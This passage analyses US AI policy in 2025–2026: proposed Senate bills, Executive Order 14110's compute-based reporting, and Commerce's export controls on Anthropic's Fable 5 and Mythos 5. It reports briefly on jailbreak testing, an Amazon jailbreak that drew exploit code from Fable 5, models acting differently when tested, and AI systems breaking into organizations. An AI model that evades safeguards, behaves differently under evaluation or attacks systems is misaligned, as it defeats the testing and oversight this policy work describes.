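Some senators have considered letting the federal government block unsafe AI models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would combine this power with a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm, and would override state AI laws. As of September 29, it was unclear whether senators would manage to introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

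### Warner's waiting periods

A July 2026 bill from Senator Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, would give officials time to examine frontier models before release. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), developers would have to register these models and give the National Security Agency the weights at least 21 days before putting a model on the market. The minimum fine is $100,000 for each day the model remains available. At that rate, a year of fines would total $36.5 million, so a company that gained $50 million from the release would still profit even if it were certain to be caught.

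The July bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model as any model that performs well, or could after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Because this definition has no compute threshold, it would cover an efficient model that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill misses. But the developer has to decide whether a model meets the definition before federal testing begins, even though that testing is one of the best ways to find out. This again rewards companies for not investigating whether their models qualify.

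Warner later introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The bill would create an AI Safety Board and provide for access to models 45 days before release. The extra weeks would help testers who have never seen the model before, though less so if they could only advise the company.

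A law that sets a waiting period also has to account for updates. If Alder improves its model every month and each version must wait 45 days, customers will always use an outdated version, and even security fixes will arrive late. If the law exempts minor updates, Alder itself will usually judge which updates are minor. Many small changes could then make the government's tests out of date, as happens to the assessment in Kwon and Casper's example.

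Warner wants action before release because he thinks some accidents could be too serious to learn from afterwards. In The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*, he dismissed talk of human extinction but worried that swarms of AI agents might take over a banking system, a water system or a hospital. He had reservations about a bipartisan bill whose backers include Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, because much of it deals with reporting incidents after they happen. Raw Story reported that Warner had earlier doubted that every AI company would have been as careful as Anthropic about the timing of a release.

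On September 29, 2026, Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). The defeat does not show how a majority would have voted, but Cruz's position also matters for the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which is waiting in his committee.

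Republican opponents of federal rules mostly argue that regulation would slow the industry down. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation," as Solender reported, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Representative Roger Williams of Texas told Reuters that the government should start by letting companies compete. Others argue that restrictions at home would give China the advantage.

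These objections are weaker against access than against approval. Federal testers could work at the same time as the company's own, so a 45-day period would not necessarily delay a release by 45 days. But an agency that held the weights of every leading American model would be an obvious target for foreign spies, and a theft there could do more damage than a theft from one company. Testing the models on the developers' premises would reduce this risk, though the testers would then depend on the developers for equipment and access.

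### The Sanders-Casar ban

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that goes much further. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Because a release would require approval, the department could block it by not acting.

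According to Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the department would also monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage, including before release, and supervise the removal of those capabilities. This could cover the internal models that the Hawley-Blumenthal ban does not. But the department would need its own people or equipment inside the companies, because otherwise it would see only what they chose to send. It would also have to determine whether a company had removed a capability or only hidden it behind safeguards.

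The ban depends on defining superintelligence, which is difficult. The summary's definition includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks." Read broadly, this might describe models that companies already sell. The sponsors' press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses a narrower definition that requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. The bill also bans systems with certain precursors of superintelligence, which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. If the department applied the deception test strictly, it would have trouble approving any capable chatbot.

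The penalties are the heaviest in any of these bills. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could dissolve companies, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." An executive who expects the company to pay any fine has more to fear from prison. The threat of prison also gives employees a reason to refuse to work on a secret training run. But prosecutors may hesitate to dissolve a large company over a disputed definition, and the bill still needs a way to discover secret runs.

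A pause would also make companies that usually resist regulation want the department to open quickly, because they could not develop their most advanced systems until it did. They would have just as much reason to press the department for weak rules. An administration that opposed the department could leave it unstaffed, but that would keep the pause in force.

Sanders and Casar argue that AI companies are losing control of their systems. They point to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and to break-ins at other organizations by models from Anthropic and Meta. Casar told reporters that companies in no other industry set the rules through voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several current employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher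 at OpenAI.

Some people who share these worries do not support the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach." Casar acknowledged that others object to a U.S. pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement, but the pause would not depend on it. If a foreign rival kept going, the pause would reduce the risk from American companies, but they would lose some of their lead.

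The proposal had no bill number when its sponsors unveiled it on September 23, and it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. As of October 1, neither chamber had passed any of these bills, and Warner expected Congress to stay away until after the November 3 election. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a combined House package on AI could reach a floor vote in December. The package's safety provisions would come from the FRONTIER Act, which relies on outside auditors. Any of these bills that have not passed by the time a new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

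## Executive Order 14110 and compulsory reporting, 2023 to 2025

President Biden required developers to report on their most powerful models without waiting for Congress to legislate. On October 30, 2023, he signed Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. In Section 4.2, he directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were developing frontier models or planned to. The reporting requirement lasted less than 15 months, because President Trump revoked the order on the day he took office.

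An executive order can use only powers that the president already has, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center describes as a Cold War-era law that gives presidents powers to ensure the nation's defense. The act lets the president demand information by regulation or subpoena, inspect a company's records and premises, and take sworn testimony. These powers give an agency strong means of checking what a company tells it. But section 4.2 of the order used the act only to gather information, so a developer that reported everything could still train and release any model.

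Because Commerce relied on a defense law, it also had to give a defense reason for its questions. The department argued that military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software would come to depend on frontier models, so the government needed to know who was building them and whether they were reliable and secure. It also wanted to prepare for enemies who might use the models to develop weapons. This is an indirect justification for asking whether a commercial chatbot is safe for the public, but it covers most of the severe risks that Anderljung and colleagues worried about.

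### What developers had to report

The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had trained it to refuse dangerous requests or added other safeguards.

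Nobody can apply that definition to a model that does not exist yet, so the order used a compute threshold of 10^26 operations until Commerce wrote a replacement. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The order also covered computing clusters (connected machines in one data center) that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second.

Developers had to report their current and planned training, including how they protected it from attack, and who owned and held the model's weights and how they kept them safe. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what they had done in response. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote guidance on such tests, the reports had to cover any tests the company had conducted on biological weapons, finding and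 exploiting software flaws, using software tools to influence events, and self-replication.

The order did not expressly require companies to run any of these tests, so a developer that skipped one had no results to report. The security reporting requirements worked better because every company that holds model weights protects them somehow and can describe how.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its location and total computing power. This applied to cloud companies as well as developers, so the government could learn from cloud companies how much computing power a developer might be renting. But a cluster report would not include the customers' names or what they were training.

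### From a survey to quarterly reports

On January 26, 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said companies had to tell the government about every new large language model and share the safety data "so we can review it." White House adviser Ben Buchanan went further, saying in an interview that the government wanted to know AI systems were safe before release and that "companies need to meet that bar," according to Carrier Management (2024). The order set no such bar, so a company whose tests went badly had to report the results but could still release the model.

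The bureau later called this exercise a pilot survey, according to The Hill. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent system (Federal Register, 2024). A company would email the bureau every quarter if it had conducted a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete any incomplete answers and seven days to clarify any unclear ones. A separate survey would cover models trained on biological data.

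The six-month forecast was the best part of the proposal, since it could give officials time to ask about a model before it existed. But it depended on companies planning far ahead and disclosing their plans. Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer from the previous section, has no reportable plans when notices are due on April 15. On April 20 it decides to train a model, which it does from May 1 to May 30. The next notice is due on July 15. Even if the bureau sends its questions that day, Alder has until August 14 to answer them. By then it could have been using the model internally for almost 11 weeks, or have released it, without missing a deadline.

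After reporting once, a company would have to keep writing to the bureau for the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing new to report. These confirmations would take almost no effort and would make hiding a later model riskier, because the company would have to make a false statement to the government instead of staying silent. A company that never filed a first report would not have to confirm anything, so the bureau would have to find it some other way.

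### Objections to the proposed rule

Business groups mainly objected to the schedule. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, considered quarterly reports too burdensome, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024), asked for annual ones. The bureau had estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year and thought at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. With 15 companies, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. Agencies often underestimate such burdens, but even several times that amount would be small for a company that can afford a frontier model.

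An annual report would also come too late to be much use. A cluster at the order's threshold can complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a month, as the calculation below shows, so a company could train and release several models between reports. Even quarterly reporting leaves the gap in Alder's case. A short notice before each large run and a fuller report once a year might be a better compromise.

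CCIA also asked for consistent guidance on measuring compute and for an explicit promise that reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests. Consistent guidance would help the government as much as the companies, because the government can't compare reports based on different ways of counting operations. The request for an exemption was largely a request for reassurance, since the bureau had already promised to treat the reports as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which forbids publication unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defense. Companies had good reason to want confidentiality, because thieves could use a description of how they protect their weights. But it also kept the reports from outside researchers and rival developers, who might have noticed an implausible claim.

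Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that a compute threshold could miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. The proposed rule did define a company broadly enough to include universities and "any group of persons who are organized in some manner." But few such groups could afford a run of 10^26 operations, and the bureau believed that every organization above the thresholds was a well-resourced technology company. The objection about missed models is stronger, for the reasons given earlier, and the proposed rule offered no other way to find them.

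### Penalties for silence and for lying

The proposed rule set no fines of its own. Under the Defense Production Act, willfully failing to provide required information carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is far too small to matter to a frontier developer. The company in the earlier example gained $50 million by hiding a problem, and it would keep 99.98 percent of that after paying. Prison is a more serious threat because executives would have to serve the sentence themselves. But prosecutors would have to prove willfulness, which is hard when a company can argue that it misunderstood how to count operations.

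Under a general federal law, a person who knowingly makes a false statement to a government department can go to prison for up to five years. An executive who wanted to hide a model would therefore be safer not filing than filing a false report. The government could have reduced the advantage of not filing by requiring every large AI company, not only those that had already filed, to confirm each quarter that it had nothing to report.

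### What the government received

The Commerce Department announced in *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) that developers of the most powerful systems had notified it of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and the large computing clusters they possessed. The announcement did not name the companies, give the number that had reported, or describe any of the results.

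It is also unclear which models the red-team results covered. The bureau said in September 2024 that the threshold of 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use," so many of the answers may have dealt with plans, or with tests of models too small to require a report.

There is no public sign that anyone checked the companies' answers. Commerce had the legal power to inspect premises and take sworn testimony, but did not mention doing either in its announcement. The deadlines in its proposed rule would have helped officials get complete answers, but not check whether they were true. A company could describe excellent security for its model weights and satisfy every follow-up question without being inspected.

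Commerce could also learn about models by testing them. By October 2024, its AI Safety Institute had signed agreements with two leading developers and completed tests of one new model before its release. In principle, officials could have compared their results with what the company had reported. This would have been the most direct check available, but the department did not say that it made the comparison. The tests were also voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could decline them and still answer the compulsory survey.

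### Calculating compute from outside

Whether a developer had to report at all depended on a number that it calculated itself. Outsiders can estimate that number, because training compute follows from four quantities. If N is the number of chips, S the peak speed of each chip in operations a second, U the utilization (the share of that speed the chips actually achieve) and T the length of the run in seconds, then the total compute C is

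C = N × S × U × T.

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, at 40 percent utilization. Together they perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 4 × 10^18, operations a second. Reaching 10^26 operations would take 25 million seconds, or about 289 days. With 100,000 chips at the same utilization, it would take about 29 days.

An outsider can observe some of these inputs much better than others.

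| Input | What an outsider can learn | What the outsider still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Chip sales and the size of a data center suggest how many it holds | How many of them worked on this run |
| Peak speed | The chipmaker publishes it | Which chips the company used, and in which number format |
| Utilization | Engineers can estimate a typical range | The share achieved in this run |
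| Length of the run | Electricity use can show when the data center was busy | When the run started and stopped, and what else was running |

Suppose an investigator knows that a company has 100,000 of these chips, thinks that the run lasted between 25 and 35 days, and estimates utilization at between 30 and 50 percent. Because the uncertainties multiply, the lowest estimate is about 6.5 × 10^25 operations and the highest about 1.5 × 10^26, so the run may have been well below the threshold or well above it. Even if the investigator knew the exact dates, the company could claim that it used half its chips for other work.

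Electricity use has the same weakness. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, then 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts, which the power company can easily measure. But the chips also draw power when they are used to answer customers' questions, so a steady load for a month might come from a training run, a popular product, or both.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* seem to disagree about how well regulators can track training from outside, but they can both be right. An outsider can usually tell that a company is able to train a very large model, but needs records from the company or whoever runs the chips to establish that a particular model used more than 10^26 operations.

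A regulator also needs to define an operation. Training consists mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding a third, which a developer could count as one operation or two. Commerce's proposed rule counted it as two. If a developer counted it as one, a run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations would become 8 × 10^25, below the reporting threshold. For clusters, the rule also excluded the higher speeds that chips reach through sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the multiplications. Each of these choices can change a total by a factor of two, which can determine whether the rule applies.

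The order's cluster reports would have made the calculation more useful. A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations a second equals 100,000 of the chips in the example. At 40 percent utilization, it can perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If a company reported such a cluster but no large training runs for a year, officials would have good reason to ask how it was using the chips. The company would have to explain, and although the explanation might be innocent, officials could check it against electricity bills and computer logs.

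This check would miss smaller clusters. A company with 90,000 chips would not have to report its cluster, yet it could reach 10^26 operations in about 32 days. Even the company with 10,000 chips could do so within a year. A lower cluster threshold would have closed much of the gap, but it would also have brought in more reports from cloud companies that train no models of their own.

The September proposal changed the definition of a cluster by dropping the condition that the machines be in a single data center, so a company could no longer avoid reporting by spreading a cluster across several buildings. But it also raised the minimum connection speed between machines from 100 to 300 gigabits a second, so a cluster connected at 200 would no longer count.

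### Reports from cloud providers

Biden's order also sought information from companies that rent out computing power. In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those that trained large AI models with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The proposal relied on the president's emergency economic powers rather than the Defense Production Act.

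A provider would have 15 days to file a report after a transaction that could lead to such a training run, or after learning of one. The report would give the customer's name, address, owners, payment details and internet addresses. It would also give the estimated number of operations, the planned start and end dates, the type of chip, and how the customer protected the model's weights. These details include most of the inputs to the compute calculation, and they would come from a company that had not designed the model and had its own billing records.

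The proposal dealt well with deliberate ignorance. A provider would count as knowing about a training run if it was aware of a high probability of one, and officials could infer that awareness if the provider had willfully avoided the facts. A cloud company that rented 100,000 chips to a foreign AI developer could not protect itself by never asking what they were for. The duty would also apply if a small project grew during training until it met the definition. It would apply, too, if an American company invested in a foreign developer by giving it computing credits and had reason to believe the credits would be used for such a run.

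The government proposed much heavier penalties for a cloud provider that hid a customer's model than it could impose on a developer that hid its own. A provider that broke the rule could face a civil fine of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a $100 million rental, the maximum would be $200 million, so a 10 percent chance of paying it would be enough to cancel a $20 million profit on the deal. Willful violations could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

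But the rule covered only foreign customers, so it would not have provided a second source of information about most leading American developers. Providers would not have had to verify an American customer's identity unless a foreign owner joined the account or someone resold the service abroad. A provider would therefore not have reported an American company that rented an entire data center to train a frontier model. The proposal relied on emergency powers concerning foreign cyberattacks, which explains the limit but does not justify it as AI policy.

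A developer that owns its data centers would escape even a broader version of the rule, because there would be no rental to report. This is the most serious gap, since the companies that can afford to build frontier models are also among those most able to build data centers. Officials would need to get information about these companies from chip suppliers or electricity companies, or inspect the data centers. The Defense Production Act would have allowed such inspections, but the government had no routine for conducting them.

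Foreign developers had ways around the rule too. The bureau proposed to exclude the foreign subsidiaries of American providers, after commenters argued that including them would exceed the president's order. A developer could therefore try renting from one of these subsidiaries instead of the parent company. It could also divide its work among several providers so that none would see the whole run. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to report to the provider, which would pass the reports to Commerce and suspend resellers that refused. This requirement would help only if the provider could tell that a reseller was hiding a customer.

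The bureau apparently never adopted the rule. FR Tracker, a site that tracks federal regulations, lists no final version in its record of the proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), though such sites can be incomplete.

### The end of the order

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Commerce had not adopted the quarterly reporting rule, so its survey never became a permanent system. The Defense Production Act remained in force, and Trump could have used it to continue the survey, but he chose not to.

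A president can easily remove a duty that a predecessor created without Congress. A developer that expects this has less reason to build the records and staff it would need to comply, even before the government changes. Revocation also limits what officials can learn. Regular reports are valuable mainly because an agency can compare a company's forecasts with what it later builds and find out which companies are reliable. Less than a year passed between the survey and the revocation, which left little time for such comparisons, and confidentiality prevented anyone outside the government from making them later.

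The order's compute threshold outlasted its reporting requirement. CSIS traces the high compute thresholds in later American bills to Biden's order, and some states have used such thresholds in laws that require developers to publish safety information. In a June 2026 order, Trump asked companies to voluntarily give the federal government early access to their models.

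## The voluntary review order and the Anthropic export license of June 2026

Trump's order of June 2, 2026 invited AI companies to show the government their most powerful models before releasing them. Ten days later, without any new law, his Commerce Department told Anthropic that no foreign national could use its two newest models without a license. In response, the company shut down both models, which were already in use, for everyone.

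### The order of June 2

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals mainly with models that can break into computers. Anthropic had previewed such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model can find very complex software flaws and work out how to exploit them, and Anthropic claims that it has found thousands.

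The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model." After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether each model qualifies. Unlike a compute threshold, this approach can cover a capable model that was trained with relatively little compute. But because the tests are secret, a developer can't determine on its own whether its model qualifies. It has to ask the government to assess the model, and a company that doesn't want to find out can decline to do so.

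The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A company could ask whether a model still in development was covered, and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" received it. The company and the government would choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company could take part while giving the government only two days of access. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, SiliconANGLE reported, citing Politico.

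Unlike Biden's 2023 order, Trump's does not require companies to report anything. It has no penalties, and the framework does not cover biological weapons or require access to models that a company uses only internally. Under the order's terms, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, secured this language because he feared that the biggest companies would capture a licensing agency, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

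The disclaimer only prevents officials from using that section to create a licensing system. A later section of the order preserves every power that departments already have by law, including the Commerce Department's power to require export licenses.

### What government testers can find

Testers who have access to a model before its release can look for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in its safeguards. To test cyber capabilities, they might check whether the model can find flaws in real software and write code that exploits them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes such tests on the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers. The model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself under the conditions tested.

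A model that succeeds in such a test has the capability, but a model that fails may have it too, because the testers may have lacked the right tools, time or skill. OpenAI acknowledges that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way of using a model. Models may also behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested.

Testers check the safeguards by trying to "jailbreak" the model, which means finding a prompt that gets it to do something its developer has tried to block. Suppose they try 3,000 prompts and none works. If attackers choose prompts in much the same way, the testers can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one prompt in 1,000 works. But an attacker who tried 10,000 prompts might still find up to ten that work. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so they may find more.

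Government testers have two advantages over a developer's own staff. Some have security clearances, so they can test for threats the developer does not know about. They can also compare models from different companies, while a developer can test its rivals' models only after they are released. Such a comparison became the main point of dispute in Anthropic's case.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations for cyber defense.

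At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter notifies an individual company that it now needs a license to export a particular item. Commerce had used these letters before, including in 2025 to restrict some of Nvidia's exports to China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that they usually concern sales to specific customers. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

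The requirement took effect immediately, and the letter threatened criminal charges, as PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reported. Anthropic could still legally have served Americans, but it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone worldwide.

Two weeks of daily talks followed. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let organizations on an approved list use Mythos 5 without a license. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time."

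On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. According to DW, a letter seen by Reuters links the decision to Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

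### What the government knew

The evidence came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Amazon is reportedly a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power. Amazon therefore had good access to the model and no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

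The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official calling the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us."

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day as the letter, that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic later tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also reproduce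 the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models.

If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little for security, because an attacker could have used another model. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and tested only what Amazon had reported. A technique that reveals a harmless capability might, with some changes, reveal a dangerous one. To rule that out, someone would have had to explore what else the technique could do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to the Mythos models.

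At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the problem with the White House. He insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026), which he attributed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce. Yet Anthropic reports that researchers at the center tested the original and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if the original safeguards were strong but had one serious flaw. Otherwise it is hard to see why a recall was justified.

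Anthropic says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous capabilities. Three days after the launch, the US government stopped the model because it was worried about Amazon's narrower technique. So either the testing missed something important or the government had not decided how serious a jailbreak must be before it acts.

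Anthropic drew the second conclusion. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies, it began to draft a common scale for jailbreaks, which would consider four things:

- how much an attacker gains compared with using existing tools
- how many kinds of attack the technique helps with
- how much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack
- how easily someone else could find the technique

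By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score close to zero for the first and low for the second. A scale like this would have given both sides a more definite basis for their arguments. But the companies would be drafting a scale used to judge their own models, and the government would still need its own testers to check their scores.

The warning came from Amazon rather than the developer, which is the most encouraging part of the story for a regulator that depends on developers. Deterrence relies on this kind of independent detection, but officials need to be able to check such reports quickly. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, a free-market critique, asks whether the government now has a kill switch for every vulnerability, whoever reports it. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions, partly because defenders were using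 the models too.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows Commerce to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave a factual basis for concern about those services. But the second provision concerns particular countries, and the letter applied equally to recipients elsewhere, such as a hospital in Canada.

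Whether anything left the country is a harder question. Rozenshtein considers three things Commerce might have been trying to control: the model's weights, its dangerous outputs, and any use of it at all.

The weights fit export law best, since sending them abroad resembles sending a machine abroad. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, which stay on the servers that run the model. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's country. A control on the weights would therefore mostly have affected the company's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the safeguards.

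Controlling outputs comes closer to the government's concern. Export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and the code for a cyberattack might qualify. But the letter named the two models and did not mention specific outputs. Most of what people ask a chatbot has nothing to do with hacking. To justify blocking all outputs, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was the factual question in dispute.

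Commerce's past statements weaken the case that it can control the use of a model over the internet. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions since then, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that Commerce does not already have this power, although legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that is in doubt.

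Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expects Commerce to respond by pointing to distillation, which means sending a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. If foreign companies can copy a model's capabilities this way, access to the model may be almost as good as having it. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of distillation. The essay replies that export rules already face a similar problem with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the deemed-export rule still exempts that version.

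The reply is a strong reading of the rules. As a matter of policy, distillation is a real concern, but it requires a very large number of queries, so a limit on bulk use would address it without cutting off someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet.

Anthropic might also have argued that export rules exempt software that has been widely disseminated. This argument would have been stronger for Fable 5, which was open to the public, than for Mythos 5, which was not. Overall, the Harvard essay describes the legal basis as novel and uncertain. Rozenshtein was somewhat more favorable, calling the authority "plausible," but he wrote on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter.

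Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 with twelve questions. They asked what tests Commerce had relied on, whether it had applied the same standard to other models, and whether it had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires before the department controls an emerging technology. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) reproduces the letter.

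At the July hearing, Kessler said there had been no interagency review and none was required, because an is-informed letter does not go through the same process as a license. The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but they do not have to approve the letters. Commerce can therefore impose a license requirement alone, while a company that applies for the license may have to satisfy four departments. Kessler's answer explains the bureau's usual practice with these letters, but it does not settle whether a letter that relies on the emerging-technology provision can skip the process attached to that provision.

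The courts may never decide whether Commerce had the authority to issue the directive. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, partly on the grounds that it exceeded Commerce's authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which allowed it to argue that the case was moot. If a court accepts that argument, Commerce could claim the same authority against another company.

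### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the government's request. Quartz (2026) reports that the White House's science and technology policy office made the request together with the national cyber director's office. The group was to start with 20 partners, and Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer."

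Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI warned in its announcement that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and from people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company presented the arrangement as temporary, for the period before the government created the review process it had promised. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, twelve days after the preview began.

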